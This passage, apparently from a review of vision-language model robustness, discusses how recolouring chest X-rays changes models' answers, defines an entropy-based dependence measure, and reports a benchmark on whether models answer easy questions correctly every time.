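General-purpose vision-language models take an image and a question as input and reply in text. They usually generate that text partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question about the same image. This complicates a contrastive test, because a model that answers "yes" about the original and "no" about a tinted copy may have changed its answer by chance, not because of the tint.

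Vohra, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Mutual Colormap Dependence*, dealt with this by also asking repeatedly about the unchanged image. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B. For 64 chest X-rays, they asked each model whether there was evidence of a particular problem, such as a collapsed lung. They showed every X-ray in grey and in five colour schemes that replace each shade of grey with a colour, and asked about each version three times. All six schemes keep the order from dark to light, so the structures in the X-ray remain visible. The researchers told the models to ignore the colours.

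Their measure compares how much the answers vary overall with how much they vary within one colour scheme. If $p_k$ is the distribution of answers under scheme $k$ and $\bar p$ is the average over all $K$ schemes, then

$$\text{dependence}=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)\qquad\qquad H(p)=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$$

With only two colour schemes, a model that always answers "yes" in grey and "no" in colour has a dependence of $\log 2$, or 0.69. A model that answers "yes" half the time in both has a dependence of zero, because its answers vary just as much when the colours stay the same.

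All four models' answers varied with the colour scheme far more than chance would explain. For Claude, at least one of the five colour schemes reversed the majority answer on 29 of the 64 X-rays, compared with about 4 expected from asking again about the grey image. Qwen's accuracy fell from 54% in grey to between 32% and 41% in colour, mostly because it declined to answer more often.

The models weren't good at this task to begin with, which probably made their answers easier to change. Half of the X-rays had a positive label, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Claude's majority answer on the grey versions matched the label for 37 of the 64 X-rays (58%), and 17 of its 29 reversals were among those 37. The labels contain errors because a program extracted them from written reports. This makes the accuracy figures less reliable, but the finding that recolouring changed the answers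 doesn't depend on the labels.

The effect was less consistent in a version of the test that took only one answer per colour scheme. That version also included questions about other medical images and a task of counting cell nuclei. Recolouring clearly added disagreement in 5 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, including all three for Claude. A further reminder to ignore colour didn't reliably reduce the disagreement.

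These colour schemes change an image far more than haze does, so the results are of little use for estimating how often a faint blue tint would change an answer. They do show that a model can depend on a nuisance variable even when instructed not to.

Older models also had trouble with objects in unexpected colours. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that most models correctly answered only about 30% of questions about such objects. The models included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. The paper suggests that the models could detect the colours but assigned them to the wrong object, or gave the object's usual colour instead.

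### Right once and right every time

The newest general models make few errors on simple questions, but they don't avoid errors consistently. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 questions that most people can answer easily, and three close variants of each. More than half of the resulting 544 questions include an image. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

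Their strictest score is the chance that a model gets a question and all its variants right four times each. If the model answered version $j$ correctly $c_j$ times out of six, the score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

One wrong answer among the 24 reduces this from 1 to $5/15$, or a third. Here are the five best models, with Anthropic's best for comparison:

| Model | Right on one try | Right every time | Right every time, vision questions |
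| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |

The top five average 86% on the strict score. Some drop is inevitable when all sixteen answers have to be right. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, all sixteen would be right only 61% of the time. The models do better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions.

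The clusters are narrow, in that a model that fails on one version of a question usually gets the other three right. But different models often fail on the same version. In one set of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version and gave 78 wrong answers out of 108, while there were only 11 wrong answers in total across the other three versions. So, as with convolutional networks, a second model is less of a safeguard than its overall accuracy suggests.

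Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning does little to prevent them. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and procedural questions but by only 3 on vision questions. Most of the perception errors concern positions and counts. One category covers colours, sometimes in misleading light, but Kelly and colleagues report accuracy only for vision as a whole.

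This is evidence that a high average can hide repeatable failures in current models, but it isn't evidence about image context, because the variants change the objects or the layout. They sometimes change the correct answer as well, and a context-change test has to keep the label fixed.

The error rates also don't carry over to everyday images, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of mostly older models had got wrong, and an image generator made many of the pictures. People make mistakes on these questions too. A single person answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. At that rate, they would get all four versions right about 68% of the time if the errors were independent. Other questions that people find easy can be much harder for models. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions, the best of eight models answered only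 65.6% correctly, even with three tries at each.

Someone could check whether a current model has the problem seen with EuroSAT by running the contrastive tint test, asking the model several times to identify the land use in each version of a tile.
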